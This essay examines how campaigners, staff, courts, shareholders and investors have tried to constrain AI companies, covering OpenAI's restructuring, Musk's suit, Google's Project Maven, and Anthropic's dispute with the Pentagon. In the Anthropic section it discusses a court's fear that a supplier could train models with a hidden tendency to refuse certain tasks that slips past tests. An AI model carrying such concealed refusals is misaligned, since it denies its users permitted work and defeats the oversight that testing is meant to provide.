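In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled it, and the company capped investors' returns. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* recounts that investors reportedly balked at the board's control after it briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. In 2024 OpenAI planned to remove that control.

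### Two campaigns with different aims

On 9 April 2025 more than 50 Californian nonprofits and labour groups, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The petition formally required him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked him to sue to halt OpenAI's restructuring, account for the full value of the charity's assets, and transfer those assets to nonprofits with independent boards. The petitioners thought as much as $300 billion might be at stake.

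Two weeks later, former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. They argued that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission, and that a charity meant to make AGI safe for everyone should not hand control of it to a business. They also wrote that "no sale price can compensate for loss of control", NBC DFW reported.

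The two campaigns were allies, but their aims differed. A large payment to independent charities would have met much of the petitioners' demand, but it would not have addressed the concern of Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who signed the letter and told the AP he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created".

On 5 May OpenAI partly retreated. The nonprofit would keep control, and the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The new structure still gave investors the uncapped returns they wanted.

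Altman told staff that the decision followed discussions with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders. His thanks to civic leaders are weak evidence of their influence, and ten days later OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The timing also suggests that the officials mattered more. Jennings had opened her review in response to news of OpenAI's plan in October 2024, six months before either campaign. She and Bonta could have gone to court to block the restructuring, which explains the retreat better than an open letter does. The campaigners gave them legal arguments, insiders' testimony and public support for a fight with a very popular company, but it is unclear whether the officials would have settled for less without this help.

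### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 both officials agreed not to object to the restructuring, on conditions.

| What campaigners asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Halt the restructuring | It went ahead in a changed form |
| Keep the nonprofit in control | The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors |
| Establish and protect the full value of the charity's assets | The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion |
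| Move the assets to independent nonprofits | Refused |
| A genuinely independent board | At least two nonprofit directors must stay off the company's board, within a year |

The conditions on safety are stricter than the table suggests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The states preserved this power, which the committee already had. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on its board.

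The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The nonprofit must tell Bonta at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or mission. This gives him time to go to court, but he cannot veto the change himself.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. His doubt is reasonable, since the two boards had mostly the same members. The attorneys general could test it by asking whether Kolter's committee or Altman ordered the halt to OpenAI's model rollout in September 2026.

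Whether the nonprofit received fair value is also still in dispute. Delaware hired a financial adviser to analyse the deal, but a commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that no independent appraiser confirmed that the value was fair. The petitioners' coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, has since asked Bonta to revisit his agreement and to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, which it calls "self-dealing" by OpenAI's leaders, according to Russell. Bonta's office said it had an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, according to the Fortune commentary.

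The campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI got most of what it asked for, while the one to move the assets got little. OpenAI could have ignored both campaigns if the attorneys general had done so, and a company without charitable origins can ignore this kind of petition altogether.

### Elon Musk's suit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. He sued in 2024, after he had started a rival AI company. He wanted more than $180 billion in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of the conversion, according to Capital Brief. (Other outlets gave a lower sum.)

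Musk's case against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Jurors believed Musk had known by 2021 of the conduct he complained about, and the law gave him three years to sue.

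The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge suggested Musk would struggle on appeal, because when he learned of the conduct is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

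Musk lost because he missed a deadline that does not apply to Bonta. California law gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charity's duties. Unlike Musk, a public official also has no competing AI company. Persuading an official to act may therefore be more useful to campaigners than finding a rich plaintiff.

### What staff can refuse

An American employer can generally dismiss someone who refuses a lawful assignment. Laws such as SB 53 protect employees who report certain dangers, but not those who decline to work on a model. Employees have influence mainly because they are hard to replace and can join a competitor, and they have much more when they act together.

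The best-known example of staff pressure is from Google in 2018. The company had joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff in June that the company would not renew the contract. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

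The evidence that employees caused this decision is unusually good. Gizmodo reported that Greene, a decision-maker, told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. She was explaining the decision in private and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the protesters' power.

The effect did not last. Other contractors took over the work, so the Pentagon still got its system. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. By then the company had less to fear from its staff, partly because the technology industry had been cutting jobs and its competitors were also seeking military contracts.

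Staff do not always press for caution either. OpenAI employees got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, and many of them stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put at risk.

A company can safely ignore objections from its staff when the objectors are few or easy to replace. It can ignore even a large group if its members are unlikely to quit.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

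In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government disagreed over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the two uses of AI that many employees opposed. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using versions of Claude under a policy that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of stopping a banned use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

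In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on killing without human control and on the use of Americans' data. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with the data. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries, or force it to supply Claude under a law for essential industries. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

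Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued the government in two courts on 9 March. In the California case, 38 employees of other major AI companies filed a brief arguing that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing AI's risks openly. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she cited the brief as evidence that the government's actions would deter others from speaking. The brief therefore influenced the wording of the judgment, but she might well have ruled the same way without it, since the government did not dispute the point.

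Charles Camosy organised a brief from 14 Catholic scholars defending Anthropic's two limits. The scholars called the company "a responsible and moral corporate citizen", according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. They added that they did not necessarily support the company or the goals of AI development, Zeale reported.

The scholars also filed in the other case, before a federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists 15 briefs for Anthropic in the main round, from former judges, military leaders, technology trade groups, investors and others, and one for the Pentagon. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, so the number and variety of Anthropic's supporters evidently did not decide the case.

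Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the supply chain risk designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

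Katsas's concern has some technical basis. Anthropic cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it trains the replacements, and one of these could contain a hidden tendency to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests would be inadequate. Still, tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The scenario the majority feared was therefore possible, though the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned it.

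What Anthropic did is also open to a democratic objection, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a lawyer at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute argues that a critical supplier should not reserve control over lawful military uses. The objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but it does not justify punishing a company for declining a contract.

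The rulings concern different laws, and both currently stand. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. On 13 October, the company asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. While the petition was pending, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree.

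Anthropic kept its two limits but did not get the Pentagon to adopt them. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Employees at those vendors could have weakened this threat by refusing the same work, but they would have had to change their own employers' contracts, which a brief supporting a competitor could not do.

### Nuns at the shareholder meeting

Shareholders can bind a company by electing its directors. They can also propose resolutions, but under most US state laws these only advise the board. Federal rules have let shareholders submit a resolution if they have held $2,000 of a listed company's shares for three years, although officials have recently made it easier for companies to leave resolutions off the ballot.

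Religious investors have used this method for more than 50 years. In 1971 the Episcopal Church asked General Motors to leave South Africa because of apartheid. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a coalition of investors that grew out of that campaign, joined one of the briefs supporting Anthropic.

In 2019 a Catholic order, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless its board found that the technology did not threaten civil rights. The resolution won 2.4% of the vote. A milder one, asking for an independent study, won 27.5%. Amazon suspended police use of the product a year later, days after IBM made a similar decision and during the protests over George Floyd's murder, which are the more likely cause. The sisters had already made the company defend the product publicly.

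At several AI companies, shareholder resolutions cannot pass without the founders' support. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Their shares carry ten votes each, while most investors' shares carry one or none. If every other share has one vote, founders with ten votes per share need only about 9.4% of the shares to hold 51% of the votes.

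Suppose, with invented numbers, that founders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a resolution asking for independent safety tests. It receives 20% of all votes, and every share votes. The other shareholders hold 49%, so the share of them who supported it is:

20 ÷ 49 ≈ 41%

The resolution won only 20% of all votes, but 40% of those outside the founders' control. If the founders held 61% of the votes, as Zuckerberg roughly does, the same 20% would be a majority of the rest (20 ÷ 39 ≈ 51%). But the resolution could not pass against the founders' votes even if everyone else supported it.

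Shareholder proposals can also fail at companies whose founders have no extra votes. Amazon gives each share one vote, and Jeff Bezos held only about 16% in 2019, so the sisters lost mainly because other investors disagreed with them. Most shares belong to funds that usually side with management on such questions.

Investors who agree can achieve much more by replacing directors than by passing resolutions. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded the oil company's largest investors to elect three of its candidates to the board. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders control enough votes to prevent this, so managers can ignore a resolution unless they fear bad publicity or want to keep a large investor happy.

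### Whether capital can do more than the Pope

Alex Friedman, co-founder of a company that supplies sustainability data to investors, argues that large owners of capital can succeed where religion and governments cannot. In the Irish Examiner's *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, he notes that sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and large endowments manage more than $75 trillion. A pension fund that owns part of almost every industry would lose from a catastrophe anywhere, so it has a financial reason to want AI companies to be careful, even when one of them might gain by taking a risk that endangers everyone.

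Friedman proposes that these owners agree on common measures of AI risk, report them through an independent non-profit, and refuse to fund high-risk companies that do not pass safety audits. These audits could be much stricter than those in the White House accord, because the investors would set the terms.

OpenAI's history supports his belief that conditional money is powerful. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Neither a pope nor a campaign group could threaten to withhold that much. But SoftBank used its leverage to speed up a restructuring that, as first planned, would have removed the nonprofit's control. Such leverage could promote safety only if investors chose to use it that way.

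Friedman's compact would be hard to organise. The funds he refers to hold $75 trillion, which equals about 70% of the world's annual output, but the world's assets are worth several times more. If half of these funds refused to invest in a reckless company, other investors could take their place and perhaps earn higher returns. Many of the largest funds also belong to governments. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have invested in leading AI developers, partly to gain a place for their countries in the industry. The rivalry between states that Friedman hopes to avoid would therefore reappear among the investors.

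He also says the plan carries no antitrust risk, which seems too confident. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings and climate commitments to reduce coal production. A judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Sharing data through a non-profit might be safe, but agreeing to withhold capital looks more like the conduct the states complained about.

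The contrast with the Pope is also too sharp. Friedman's own precedent is the Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code for American companies in South Africa. Its author, Leon Sullivan, was a Baptist minister on General Motors' board. His moral authority helped persuade investors to adopt the code, and their money gave companies a reason to follow it. Ten years later, Sullivan abandoned the principles and called for companies to leave South Africa because apartheid was still in place. Leo XIV could similarly ask Catholic pension funds and universities to invest only in AI companies that accept independent tests. These investors would have too little money to stop a developer alone, but they could recruit larger funds.

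### What stock-market listings would change

Anthropic has published a share prospectus, and the verdict against Musk removed an obstacle to an OpenAI listing, as Fortune (2026) reported. A listed company must publish audited accounts and describe serious risks. If it misleads investors about its safety practices and the share price falls when they learn the truth, they can sue. Breaking a safety promise, which once risked only a company's reputation, can therefore also cost it a lot of money.

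Going public would also let many more people sue over the mission itself. Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations. While such a company is private, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of it can sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, 2% was worth $10 billion. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less, so a few religious orders could meet it together. They would still probably lose, because Delaware judges rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

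New shareholders would have little control over who runs OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors through its special shares, and would keep that power even if it sold the rest of its stake. Anthropic's trust can select some of its directors. These arrangements limit investors much as founders' extra votes do at Meta, but for a different purpose. They could defeat a safety resolution from a group of nuns as well as a hedge fund's attempt to replace directors who had delayed a profitable model.

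The share price would put pressure on the directors anyway. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months, investors could sell immediately, and employees paid partly in shares would lose savings. But being able to sell their shares would also let some employees afford to resign. A company with plenty of cash could wait for the price to recover, but one that needed to raise billions for computing power might release the model early.
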